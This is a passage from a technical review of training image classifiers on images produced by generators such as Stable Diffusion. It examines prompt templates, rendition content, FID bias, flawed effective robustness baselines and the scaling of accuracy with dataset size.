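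Bansal and Grover addressed the question directly by comparing generated images with an equal number of images from other sources. Two of these controls alter existing photographs:

- DeepAugment, introduced by Hendrycks and colleagues, passes each photograph through a network that normally reproduces or sharpens its input, and randomly disturbs the network on the way. Some internal signals become zero, for example, and others change sign. The output is a distorted picture in which the object is still recognisable.
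- PixMix blends photographs with intricate pictures such as fractals.

Training on both ImageNet and Stable Diffusion images gave higher accuracy under natural distribution shifts than these augmentation methods did, so the kind of images added matters.

Augmentation alone can produce part of the effect. In the original experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, DeepAugment raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 36.1% to 42.2%. Combining it with AugMix, which layers several simple distortions on each image, raised accuracy to 46.8%. Neither method adds paintings or toys to the training set. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute such gains to the classifier relying less on natural textures, such as fur or wood grain, which drawings and embroidery do not reproduce. Generated images could have a similar effect even when they look like photographs, because their fine texture differs from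 that of camera images.

### Prompts for photographs and prompts for renditions

To find out which prompts matter, Bansal and Grover repeated mixed training on ImageNet-100 with different templates. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Images added to the photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 49.8 |
| "a photo of a {class}" | 35.7 | 59.5 |
| "a rendition of a {class}" | 46.3 | 67.8 |
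| All 80 templates | 48.4 | 71.2 |

Images generated with all 80 templates add 20 points on sketches and 21 on ImageNet-R. Images prompted as photographs account for 7 and 10 of those points, respectively. Changing "photo" to "rendition" in the prompt adds another 11 points on sketches and 8 on ImageNet-R. Both sets of images come from the same generator and cover the same classes, so the difference must come from what the pictures show. This is the most direct evidence that renditions in the training set cause much of the gain.

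The effect of the "photo" template needs a separate explanation, and there are at least three candidates. Stable Diffusion may produce some illustrations even when prompted for a photograph; Sariyildiz and colleagues found illustrations among images generated from the class name alone. The unnatural texture of generated images may work like DeepAugment. The additional training may itself help a little, and more so with 100 classes, where there are only about 130,000 photographs. Removing every illustration from the "photo" images and training again would show how much the illustrations contribute.

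The ImageNet-R results also cover few classes, only 19 of the 100. At the average class size, those 19 contain about 2,850 pictures, and the gain from the "photo" template means about 280 more of them are classified correctly. The four training sets rank in the same order on ImageNet-Sketch, which covers all 100 classes, so the ranking does not depend on those 19.

### How closely the templates match ImageNet-R

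CLIP's developers wrote the 80 templates for classifying images, not generating them. CLIP compares a picture with sentences about each class, and *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that combining 80 sentences per class raised its ImageNet accuracy by 3.5 points over a single default sentence.

Of the 80 templates, 34 name a rendition. They cover 17 kinds of rendition, with two wordings for each, such as "a tattoo of a {class}" and "a tattoo of the {class}". Hendrycks and colleagues list 15 of the search terms they used to collect ImageNet-R, and 13 of those 15 have a counterpart among the templates.

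| Search term for ImageNet-R | Matching template |
|---|---|
| art | "art of a {class}" |
| cartoon | "a cartoon {class}" |
| embroidery | "the embroidered {class}" |
| graffiti | "graffiti of a {class}" |
| line drawing | "a drawing of a {class}" |
| origami | "the origami {class}" |
| painting | "a painting of a {class}" |
| plastic object | "a plastic {class}" |
| plush object | "a plushie {class}" |
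| sculpture | "a sculpture of a {class}" |
| tattoo | "a tattoo of a {class}" |
| toy | "a toy {class}" |
| video game | "a {class} in a video game" |
| graphics | none |
| pattern | none |

The match with ImageNet-Sketch is even closer, since two of the templates, "a sketch of a {class}" and "a sketch of the {class}", are almost the same as the search phrase that Wang and colleagues used. But none of the 80 templates mentions a room, an object's rotation or a camera viewpoint, the three things that Barbu and colleagues varied to make ObjectNet difficult.

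If Bansal and Grover used the templates equally often, about 550,000 of their 1.3 million generated images came from prompts for renditions. ImageNet's own training set contains very few renditions. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) used an automatic style classifier to look for them. The classifier found about 5,000 (0.4% of the images) with a strict threshold that accepts only clear cases, and about 15,000 (1.2%) with a looser one.

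Bansal and Grover contrast their approach with methods that generate images for a known target. *Not Just Pretty Pictures* (2022) describes one such method, which starts from a training photograph and uses prior knowledge of the test domains to choose prompts. For two of its benchmarks, it makes three new versions of every photograph, one for each style in the test data. Bansal and Grover instead used an existing list of templates and did not tailor it to their test sets. However, the list includes most of the styles in ImageNet-R, so the practical difference is small for a classifier tested on that benchmark.

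ImageNet-R therefore doesn't test unfamiliar styles for this classifier or for the network pretrained on Instagram pictures. It still has some value because it tests whether a classifier that learned from Stable Diffusion's imitations of tattoos and toys can recognise ones made by people. The 14-point gain shows that the imitations are useful for training.

The template ablation also limits how much the exact match in wording can explain. The single template "a rendition of a {class}" names no medium, yet it brought accuracy on ImageNet-R to within 3.4 points of that achieved with the full set of templates. Asking for renditions in general therefore produced most of the effect, although the word "rendition" may lead Stable Diffusion to produce paintings, drawings and other common styles. A stricter test would leave out the templates for some styles, such as tattoos and origami, and score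 the ImageNet-R pictures in those styles separately. If accuracy on those pictures rose almost as much as before, the classifier would have learned something that carries over to new styles.

### Generators limited to ImageNet

Stable Diffusion can supply renditions because it learned from web images. Bansal and Grover examined the role of that training with two other generators: a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet and the version of Stable Diffusion they had fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs. The fine-tuned version allows the closer comparison because it differs from the original only in the fine-tuning.

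Mixed training with images from the fine-tuned generator gave a ResNeXt-50 an accuracy of 28.2% on sketches. That is 3 points above training on photographs alone, whereas images from the original generator had added 15. On ImageNet-R, the fine-tuned generator's images brought no gain at all. (The paper's discussion of this experiment gives the sketch figure as 56.2%, which appears to be a misprint, since its results table has 28.2%.)

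Fine-tuning the generator for one pass over ImageNet's photographs therefore removed about four-fifths of the benefit on sketches and all of it on ImageNet-R. The classifier trained with the fine-tuned generator's images still had twice as many training images as ImageNet alone, and the extra images still came from a diffusion model, so neither the number of images nor the use of a diffusion model can explain most of the gain.

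Fine-tuning most likely made the generator's output more like ImageNet's photographs and so removed the renditions. It could also have changed other properties of the images, such as their texture or their variety within a class, and the accuracy figures do not distinguish between these explanations. The figures do show that a generator adds less to ImageNet when it imitates the dataset more closely, at least for a classifier that is also trained on the real photographs.

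### The same experiment with real renditions

If renditions are the cause, real ones should have the same effect as generated ones. Some models pretrained on large web collections did better on ImageNet-R than models trained with DeepAugment. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) left open whether renditions in those collections were the reason, because nobody knew how many the collections contained.

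Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured how many renditions there are in LAION, the collection used to train Stable Diffusion, and then controlled their number. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, according to whether the picture preserved fine texture. They trained classifiers on most of these labels and applied them to a version of LAION with 200 million images. The classifiers identified 7.9% of the images as renditions at the strict threshold and 13.9% at the looser one. The lower figure is about 20 times ImageNet's share by the same measure.

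The team then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each. One training set contained only natural images. In others, the team replaced 13 or 16 million of the natural images with renditions. The last was a random sample of LAION. The table gives average accuracy in percent on two groups of test sets. The first group is the ImageNet validation set, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and the photographs from DomainNet, a benchmark that shows the same objects in several styles. The second is ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and DomainNet's five other styles.

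| Training images (57 million in each case) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9 | 22.0 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6 | 40.7 |

Including renditions in the training set nearly doubled accuracy on renditions and made almost no difference on photographs, which closely resembles Bansal and Grover's pattern. No generator was involved and every model had the same number of training images, so the two main complications in the ImageNet experiments don't apply. The average over photographs could hide a small gain on one test set and a small loss on another, but a large gain on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet would have been visible.

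Replacing 16 million images instead of 13 million added only one point. The random sample did about as well with fewer clear renditions (the team estimates between 4.5 and 8 million), although it also contained many ambiguous images. The team also added renditions to natural image sets of different sizes. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. This fits the success of mixed training on ImageNet, where the classifier already learns what the objects look like from 1.3 million photographs.

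CLIP learns from captions instead of class labels, and these training sets are more than 20 times the size of Bansal and Grover's. The comparison therefore supports the explanation but doesn't prove that generated and real renditions work in exactly the same way. It also doesn't show how many real renditions would match 1.3 million generated images.

### Distances between training and test images

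Bansal and Grover also measured how closely the real and generated training images resemble each test set. They used the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), a standard measure for judging image generators. A network called Inception first turns every image into a list of 2,048 numerical features. For each of the two image sets, FID then uses only the average of the features and their covariance, which describes how the features vary together:

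FID = ‖μ − ν‖² + Tr(A) + Tr(B) − 2 Tr((A^½ B A^½)^½)

Here μ and ν are the two averages, A and B are the two covariance matrices, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term grows as the averages differ more, and the remaining terms grow as the covariance matrices differ more. If generated images have a lower FID to ImageNet-Sketch than photographs do, they resemble the sketches more closely by this measure.

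FID needs many images, but Bansal and Grover computed it separately for each class. ImageNet-Sketch has 50 images per class, ImageNet-R has about 150 on average, and ImageNet-V2 has only ten. A covariance estimated from 50 images can show variation in at most 49 of 2,048 independent directions, and one estimated from ten images can show it in at most nine.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* that the bias of the usual FID calculation is, in the worst case, proportional to d²/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of images. The number of images needed for a reliable estimate therefore grows with the square of the number of features, which is about 4.2 million for 2,048 features. The exact requirement depends on the data, but 50 images are too few.

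*CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) computes FID on progressively smaller subsets of the same sets of medical images, using a different feature network. At 50 images, FID was a median 29% higher than at 600, although the generator and the data had not changed. KID, a related distance without this sample-size bias, stayed level on the same images.

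Comparing the distances of different test sets is therefore unreliable. ImageNet-V2 could seem further from the training photographs than it is, only because it has ten images per class. Comparing the distances from real and generated training images to the same test set is safer, because the number of test images is equal and part of the bias cancels out.

The rest of the bias may not cancel. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) reports that the bias varies between generators, and that the ranking of two independently trained generators with the same architecture reversed as the number of images changed. The bias can also differ between real and generated pictures of a class, so only a wide gap between their distances is good evidence. The absolute values are hard to compare with those in other work, since *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception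 Distance* (2022) found that FID changes noticeably even between versions of the Inception network.

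## Effective robustness scores for models trained on generated images

Bansal and Grover also scored their classifiers by effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy on a shifted test set with the accuracy expected of an ordinary model that does equally well on ImageNet. Averaged over four shifted test sets, classifiers trained only on generated images scored 35.6 points, and those trained on both generated images and photographs scored 8.6. On all four sets, however, the ResNeXt-50 trained only on generated images was less accurate than the one trained on photographs. Most of the 35.6 points come from predicting the expected accuracy by extending a straight line far below the accuracies of ordinary classifiers, a problem that doesn't affect the scores for mixed training.

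### Definition and origin

More accurate ImageNet classifiers usually do better on shifted test sets too, so a gain on a shifted set need not mean that a training method makes a classifier more robust. Rohan Taori and five co-authors proposed a correction in 2020, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They define the effective robustness of a model f as

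ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is the model's accuracy on ImageNet, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test set, and β is the baseline curve. They fitted the curve only to standard models, meaning networks trained on the ImageNet-1K photographs without any technique for increasing robustness. An ordinary model therefore scores about zero.

For example, Recht and colleagues found a line for ImageNet-V2 that predicts a model's accuracy as 1.11 times its ImageNet accuracy minus 20.2 points. A model with 70% on ImageNet should reach 57.5% on ImageNet-V2, so if it reaches 60%, its effective robustness is 2.5 points. A model with 80% should reach 68.6%, so if it reaches 67%, its effective robustness is −1.6 points, which is lower than the first model's even though it classifies more ImageNet-V2 pictures correctly.

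Taori and colleagues noticed that a technique could raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both the standard and shifted test sets, which would make it useless. They therefore added relative robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the shifted test set when trained with the technique minus its accuracy there when trained without it. A useful technique should have positive effective and relative robustness.

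Effective robustness scores on ImageNet-V2 were small. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, one of the highest was 2.1 points, for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes. Scores on ImageNet-R were much larger, reaching 29.1 points for models trained on extra data and 11.2 for DeepAugment combined with AugMix.

### Why the curve uses logit or probit axes

A straight line can predict impossible accuracies. The ImageNet-V2 line above reaches zero at an ImageNet accuracy of about 18% and is negative below that. Taori and colleagues avoided this by transforming both accuracies before fitting the line:

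logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

Here w is the slope, b is the intercept, and expit is the inverse of logit, so the prediction lies between 0% and 100%. The logit stretches the two ends of the scale, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts nearly twice as much as one from 50% to 60%.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) used the closely related probit, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ, and found that either transformation made the lines fit much more precisely. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, the line had an R² of 0.996, so it accounted for 99.6% of the variation in transformed accuracy. In experiments with CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, changing the training set size or training time moved models along the line.

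They also offered a simple theory of why such lines appear. Suppose that there are two classes, and that images are points in d dimensions, scattered with spread σ around a mean μ for one class and −μ for the other. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)). Now suppose that the shift changes μ to αμ + κΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length one, and changes σ to γσ. Substituting these values gives

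Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + (κ/γσ) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

If the classifier's weights are unrelated to Δ, the last term shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so with many dimensions it almost vanishes and leaves a straight line with slope α/γ on probit axes. But if the training data contain information about Δ, the last term can be large and the classifier can lie above the line. Miller and colleagues give pretraining on other data as an example. Generated sketches and toys could have the same effect when the shift is from photographs to renditions.

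### Impossible baselines

Bansal and Grover describe their baseline as a linear function fitted to standard classifiers and mention no logit or probit transformation. Subtracting a model's effective robustness score from its accuracy gives the baseline value. The table shows this calculation for training on generated images alone, using the accuracies of their ResNeXt-50, which scored 32.4% on the ImageNet validation set. The last column gives relative robustness, which here is the difference in accuracy from the ResNeXt-50 trained on photographs.

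| Test set | Accuracy (%) | Reported effective robustness | Implied baseline (%) | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 21.6 | 37.8 | −16.2 | −3.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.4 | 45.3 | −7.9 | −4.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 26.2 | 9.1 | 17.1 | −42.3 |
| ObjectNet | 19.4 | 49.9 | −30.5 | −21.2 |

Three of the four baselines are negative, although accuracy cannot be below zero. A classifier with 32.4% accuracy on ImageNet would therefore receive an effective robustness score of about 30 even if it got every ObjectNet picture wrong.

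The subtraction is approximate because the scores are averages over five architectures and the accuracies come from only one of them, but this mismatch cannot explain the negative ObjectNet baseline. For that baseline to reach even zero, the five classifiers trained only on generated images would need to average 49.9% on ObjectNet, and the ResNeXt-50 trained on photographs reached only 40.6%.

The likely cause is extrapolation. AlexNet, the weakest standard model that Taori and colleagues tested, has an ImageNet accuracy of 56.5%, 24 points above the generated-only ResNeXt-50. A straight line from the real-trained ResNeXt-50 to the implied ObjectNet baseline falls by about 1.5 points for every point of ImageNet accuracy lost and reaches zero at about 52%. On ImageNet-V2, the implied baseline is 17.1%, close to the 15.8% given by Recht and colleagues' line at the same ImageNet accuracy. This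 suggests that Bansal and Grover calculated the scores correctly, but from a straight line that does not hold at such low accuracies.

Their results on ImageNet-C have the same fault. At the highest severity, training only on generated images gives an accuracy of 3.3%, compared with 20.5% for training on photographs. The effective robustness reported for generated-only training is 25.5, which implies a baseline accuracy of about −22%, and accuracy can't be negative.

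The problem also affects an experiment in which Bansal and Grover varied the share of generated images in a training set fixed at 1.3 million images. Average accuracy on the shifted sets rose at first, then fell by 15% as the generated share increased from 75% to 100%. Effective robustness rose throughout, so choosing the mixture by that measure alone would have meant training only on generated images.

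### Recalculating the ObjectNet score

The simplest possible logit baseline is a line with a slope of one through the real-trained ResNeXt-50, which scored 78.4% on ImageNet and 40.6% on ObjectNet. This baseline assumes that the shift to ObjectNet divides every model's odds of a correct answer by the same factor. The real-trained model's odds fall from 3.63 on ImageNet to 0.68 on ObjectNet, so the factor is about 5.3. The generated-only model has odds of 0.48 on ImageNet, which gives expected odds of 0.09 on ObjectNet, or an accuracy of about 8%. It actually scored 19.4%, so its effective robustness is about 11 points rather than 50.

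This figure is only illustrative, because it relies on an intercept from a single model and an assumed slope. A slope of 0.8 would give a score of about 7.5, and a slope of 1.2 about 14. The calculation also uses ImageNet accuracy over all 1,000 classes, whereas Taori and colleagues use only the 113 classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet. The same calculation gives scores of roughly 17 on ImageNet-Sketch, 29 on ImageNet-R and 4 on ImageNet-V2.

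The choice of measure can reverse a result. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) defines "effective robustness" as accuracy on a shifted test set divided by ordinary accuracy, and notes that this differs from the original definition. On ImageNet-V2, the ResNeXt-50 trained only on generated images keeps 81% of its ImageNet accuracy, while the one trained on real images keeps 87%. Training only on generated images therefore looks less robust by this ratio, but more robust by the reported score of 9.1.

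### When the relation is not a line

A logit or probit transformation does not help if accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted test set have no simple relationship. Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend on ImageNet-A, where models less accurate than a ResNet-50 stay close to chance (0.5%) and accuracy rises steeply above that point. The bend occurs because ImageNet-A was filtered to keep images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so effective robustness on ImageNet-A means little for weak models.

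Some corruptions also break the pattern. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same covariance as the pictures, as their theory predicts. For every corruption, the relation was closer to linear on ImageNet-C than on the CIFAR-10 version.

The training data can also affect the relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that the relation stays curved even on probit axes when a dataset contains spurious correlations, such as a background that usually accompanies one class. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data. They prove a bound for linear classifiers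 and demonstrate the effect on synthetic and real datasets. Generated training sets also contain wrong labels, but it is unclear whether they contain enough of them, and the right kind of irrelevant features, to reverse the relation on ImageNet.

A high R², the usual evidence that a line is valid, may not be sufficient. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which studies models of tabular data, links training on uncurated text embeddings to spurious predictions of performance under distribution shift. For classifiers trained only on generated images, the safest check is whether the line holds for other models with accuracies near 32%.

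### Why ImageNet accuracy is the wrong reference

Even if the logit curve fit well, effective robustness scores could be misleading for classifiers trained only on generated images. The scores rely on the assumption that ImageNet accuracy measures performance on images like the training images, but for these classifiers the ImageNet validation set is itself a shifted test set. The change from generated images to photographs lowers their ImageNet accuracy, which lowers the baseline and raises the score, so a classifier can appear robust to another shift because its ImageNet accuracy is low.

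In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed with real images that models can appear more robust when the reference test set does not match their training data. They trained some models on ImageNet and others on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned images, and tested all of them on ImageNet-V2. The YFCC models mostly appeared more robust when ImageNet accuracy was the reference, while the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the reference was accuracy on a held-out YFCC test set.

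### Comparing models of equal accuracy

One remedy is to compare a generated-only classifier with real-trained classifiers that have equally low ImageNet accuracy. This avoids extrapolation but does not remove the mismatch in training data. Taori and colleagues trained models on between a half and a thirty-second of the ImageNet photographs. These models stayed on the ImageNet-V2 line, so they would be suitable comparisons. Their collection also includes a ResNet-50 trained with defocus blur, which has an ImageNet accuracy of only 31.9% and an effective robustness of 1.3 on ImageNet-V2. Low accuracy alone therefore does not produce a score like 9.1 when the curve uses logit axes.

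*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* matches models by ordinary accuracy using checkpoints saved early in training, which takes less compute. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, also plot many training runs and checkpoints, but they study image generators used as classifiers, not classifiers trained on generated images. The generators' accuracy on shifted data was above the ordinary trend on two of five benchmarks and followed it on two others. Results on the fifth, which contains tissue samples from different hospitals, were too noisy to draw a conclusion.

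*SELECT* (Feuer, Xu and colleagues, 2024) provides a rough comparison at low accuracy. A classifier trained on Stable Diffusion images made from class names scored 23.7% on ImageNet and averaged 10.1% on five natural shifted sets, including ImageNet-A. One trained on a blend of ImageNet and OpenImages photographs scored 24.4% on ImageNet and averaged 15.0% on shifted sets. The two averages may not cover the same test sets. If the photograph model's average also includes corrupted images, the comparison probably understates its advantage, because all the models in the main comparison did worse on corrupted images than on natural shifts.

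This result is evidence against the general claim that training only on generated images makes classifiers robust. It is weaker evidence about Bansal and Grover's classifiers, because they explicitly prompted for renditions. The photograph model's low accuracy also had an unusual cause, since many of its classes had very few training images. A model trained on a random subset of ImageNet would be a cleaner comparison.

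Bansal and Grover trained another pair of models only on generated images. The ResNeXt-50 trained on images from the fine-tuned generator scored 38.1% on ImageNet, compared with 32.4% for the model trained on images from the original generator. Despite its higher ImageNet accuracy, the first model scored only 9.4% on sketches and 18.4% on ImageNet-R, while the second scored 21.6% and 37.4%. The gap was much smaller on ObjectNet, where the first scored 16.7% and the second 19.4%. The large differences on renditions do not depend on any baseline curve, and they fit the explanation that the original generator's images contain more renditions.

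### Using two reference test sets

Shi and colleagues address the mismatch in training data by predicting shifted accuracy from two reference accuracies. If x is the accuracy on ImageNet and y is the accuracy on a test set that matches the other training collection, their baseline is

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

On logit axes, this baseline is a plane instead of a line. The fit uses models trained on each collection and on mixtures of the two, including many trained on subsets. The table compares both methods for models trained on ImageNet, LAION images or both. An R² near one means the baseline predicts accuracy under distribution shift well.

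| Measure | ImageNet accuracy only | Both reference accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| R² on ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| R² on ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 |
| Average effective robustness of LAION models | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| Effective robustness of LAION models on ImageNet-R | 9.48 | −0.65 |

The apparent robustness of the LAION models almost disappears when the baseline includes accuracy on LAION-like images. Some larger downloaded models, which Shi and colleagues did not use to fit the baseline, still had an effective robustness of 7.5 points on ImageNet-R, down from 39.8.

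The renditions in LAION probably explain why models trained on it have such high effective robustness scores when ImageNet accuracy is the only reference. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that a CLIP model trained without renditions had effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch much closer to that of a model trained on ImageNet.

The same method could apply to generated images. Bansal and Grover already made a validation set of 50,000 generated images, which could provide the second reference accuracy. A ResNeXt-101 trained on photographs scored 55.9% on it, and one trained on photographs and generated images scored 89.0%. Fitting the plane would also require classifiers trained on subsets and mixtures of the two kinds of image.

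However, Shi and colleagues assume that the two reference sets resemble each other more than they resemble the shifted sets. This assumption is doubtful for generated images when 34 of the 80 prompt templates ask for renditions. If the baseline included accuracy on the generated images, most of the effective robustness on ImageNet-R could disappear. The classifier would still recognise more renditions, but its training images would explain the gain.

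### Why the mixed-training scores are safer

For mixed training, Bansal and Grover report an effective robustness of 14.9 on ImageNet-Sketch, 16.7 on ImageNet-R, 0.5 on ImageNet-V2 and 2.3 on ObjectNet. These scores don't require extrapolating the baseline far, because the mixed and real-trained ResNeXt-50 classifiers both reach 78.4% on ImageNet, well within the range of ordinary models. In that range, a straight line and a logit line give similar baselines.

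When ImageNet accuracy does not change, effective robustness is close to the gain in accuracy on the shifted dataset. On ImageNet-C, for example, mixed training raised accuracy from 20.5% to 21.75%, for an effective robustness of 1.3. The large scores on sketches and renditions are also close to the accuracy gains of about 15 points.

The two small scores, 0.5 on ImageNet-V2 and 2.3 on ObjectNet, are less certain. The ResNeXt-50 lost accuracy on both datasets, so its relative robustness there is negative even though the average effective robustness is positive. The standard deviation between training runs was between 0.2 and 1 point, so the ImageNet-V2 score is no evidence of a benefit and the ObjectNet score is weak evidence of a small one.

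## Training on millions of generated images

Most of the experiments described so far used about as many generated images as ImageNet has photographs. Researchers have since trained classifiers on up to 64 million generated images. When classifiers are trained only on generated images, accuracy rises on every shifted test set as the training set grows. On sketches and renditions, it can exceed that of a classifier trained on all of ImageNet, but it stays lower on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. Results conflict when photographs are combined with generated images at this scale. One group's classifier became worse than one trained on photographs alone, while another group's kept improving, but the groups used different generators and training methods.

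### The scaling law

Fan and colleagues first compared 54 ways of generating a 1.3-million-image copy of ImageNet, varying the prompts, the guidance scale and the generator. The generators were Stable Diffusion and two Google models that are not public: Imagen, which removes noise directly from pixels, and Muse, which builds a picture from a fixed vocabulary of visual tokens. They then trained vision transformers on image sets made with some of these settings. The sets ranged from 125,000 images up to 8 million for Imagen and Muse and 64 million for Stable Diffusion.

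The loss on the ImageNet validation set followed a power law:

loss(D) = loss(D₀) × (D₀ / D)^k

Here D is the number of training images and D₀ is 1.3 million, the size of ImageNet. The loss is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. On logarithmic axes the relation is a straight line with slope −k, so a larger k means extra images reduce the loss faster. Ten times as many images halve the loss if k = 0.3 but reduce it by only a fifth if k = 0.1.

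The line stayed straight from 125,000 to about 4 million generated images and then flattened. Fan and colleagues suspect that the network was too small to learn more. With a larger vision transformer, the line stayed roughly straight up to 8 million images, which supports this explanation, but it bent soon afterwards.

On the validation set, k was larger for photographs than for any of the generated sets. But for some classes, including bighorn sheep and spotlights, classifiers trained on Stable Diffusion images did better than those trained on photographs, even with fewer than a million images in total.

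The slope is an imperfect measure of how much extra images help, for two reasons. First, it describes loss, and two classifiers with nearly the same loss can differ widely in accuracy. At a guidance scale of 2.0, full-sentence prompts written by a language model gave a loss of 3.27 and an accuracy of 38.4%, while class names with hypernyms gave a loss of 3.28 and an accuracy of 45.2%. Second, the larger sets had longer training runs. Fan and colleagues used 95,000 training steps for one million images and 285,000 for four million, so part of the improvement may come from the additional steps. They used the same schedule for photographs and generated images at each size, so training length doesn't bias comparisons at equal size.

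### Accuracy on the four shifted test sets

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of classifiers trained on photographs and on the smallest and largest of the generated sets with at least a million images. "Captions" are prompts based on ImageNet photographs, as the next subsection explains.

| Training images | Millions | ImageNet-V2 | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
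| Photographs | 1 | 66.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 | 15.6 |
| Photographs | 1.3 | 68.8 | 31.2 | 42.2 | 18.7 |
| Stable Diffusion, class names | 1 | 39.1 | 23.0 | 41.0 | 5.0 |
| Stable Diffusion, class names | 64 | 46.0 | 32.4 | 52.5 | 9.4 |
| Stable Diffusion, 80 templates | 1 | 40.4 | 33.5 | 52.9 | 5.1 |
| Stable Diffusion, 80 templates | 64 | 49.6 | 44.7 | 69.3 | 11.5 |
| Stable Diffusion, captions | 1 | 45.3 | 19.5 | 35.7 | 7.2 |
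| Stable Diffusion, captions | 64 | 55.0 | 32.2 | 53.2 | 16.0 |
| Imagen, captions | 1 | 51.1 | 19.6 | 39.4 | 7.9 |
| Imagen, captions | 8 | 58.7 | 27.3 | 51.0 | 16.4 |
| Muse, captions | 1 | 44.1 | 27.9 | 43.3 | 7.7 |
| Muse, captions | 8 | 51.0 | 35.6 | 53.2 | 15.7 |

With enough images, each of these generated sets beats the full ImageNet training set on ImageNet-R, and all but Imagen's beat it on sketches. Images generated with the 80 CLIP templates, many of which specify renditions, lead by 27 points on ImageNet-R and 13.5 on sketches. None of the generated sets matches the ImageNet training set on ImageNet-V2 or ImageNet-A.

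The generated sets in these comparisons have many more images. Comparing how much accuracy rises as each set grows from 125,000 to one million images helps show which kind of image is more useful at equal numbers.

| Gain in points from eight times as many images | ImageNet-V2 | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 30.4 | 23.7 | 25.7 | 13.0 |
| Stable Diffusion, class names | 16.8 | 16.4 | 23.1 | 2.6 |
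| Stable Diffusion, 80 templates | 20.8 | 25.9 | 34.4 | 2.7 |
| Stable Diffusion, captions | 22.8 | 14.5 | 21.8 | 4.9 |
| Imagen, captions | 22.0 | 14.7 | 23.8 | 5.2 |
| Muse, captions | 20.7 | 21.1 | 26.5 | 5.0 |

Fan and colleagues conclude from their slopes that generated images can scale better than photographs on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The accuracies support this for only some of the generated sets. Images from the 80 templates raised accuracy more than photographs did on both benchmarks, and images from Muse raised it slightly more only on ImageNet-R. The other three sets raised accuracy less than photographs did on both. On ImageNet-A, even the best generated set raised accuracy less than half as much as photographs did.

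Gains also shrink quickly at the largest dataset sizes. With the 80 templates, going from 4 million to 64 million images added only 2.9 points on ImageNet-R, 2.1 on sketches, 2.2 on ImageNet-V2 and 2.0 on ImageNet-A. Extra images could not make up for a lack of variety. With class names as prompts and a guidance scale of 7.5, which gives rather uniform pictures, 64 million images gave 28.9% on ImageNet-R, compared with 41.0% from one million images at a guidance scale of 2.0.

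Training on generated images looks better on ImageNet-A when the classifiers being compared are about equally accurate on ordinary photographs. A classifier trained on 500,000 ImageNet photographs scored 55.7% on the new photographs in ImageNet-V2 and 5.8% on the hard ones in ImageNet-A. One trained on 64 million caption-based images scored about the same on ImageNet-V2, 55.0%, but 16.0% on ImageNet-A.

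This is a form of effective robustness, and like other such scores for generated-only training, it is weakened by a reference test set that resembles only the photographs. The ImageNet-A filter also favours the second classifier. Some of the difference could still be a real benefit of training on each object in many more settings. But real images are a far more efficient way to raise accuracy on hard photographs. Going from 500,000 to 1.3 million photographs added 12.9 points on ImageNet-A, while going from 500,000 to 64 million caption-based images added 11.6.

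### Captions that describe real photographs

The prompts that worked best on the validation set combined a class name with a description of an ImageNet training photograph, such as "Tench, a man holding a fish". Fan and colleagues generated the descriptions with BLIP-2, a model that describes pictures in words. The classifier never sees the photographs, but the prompts carry information about what they contain, such as who holds the fish and where. If the team used the captions equally often, each of the 1.3 million photographs would have supplied the description for about 50 images in a generated set of 64 million.

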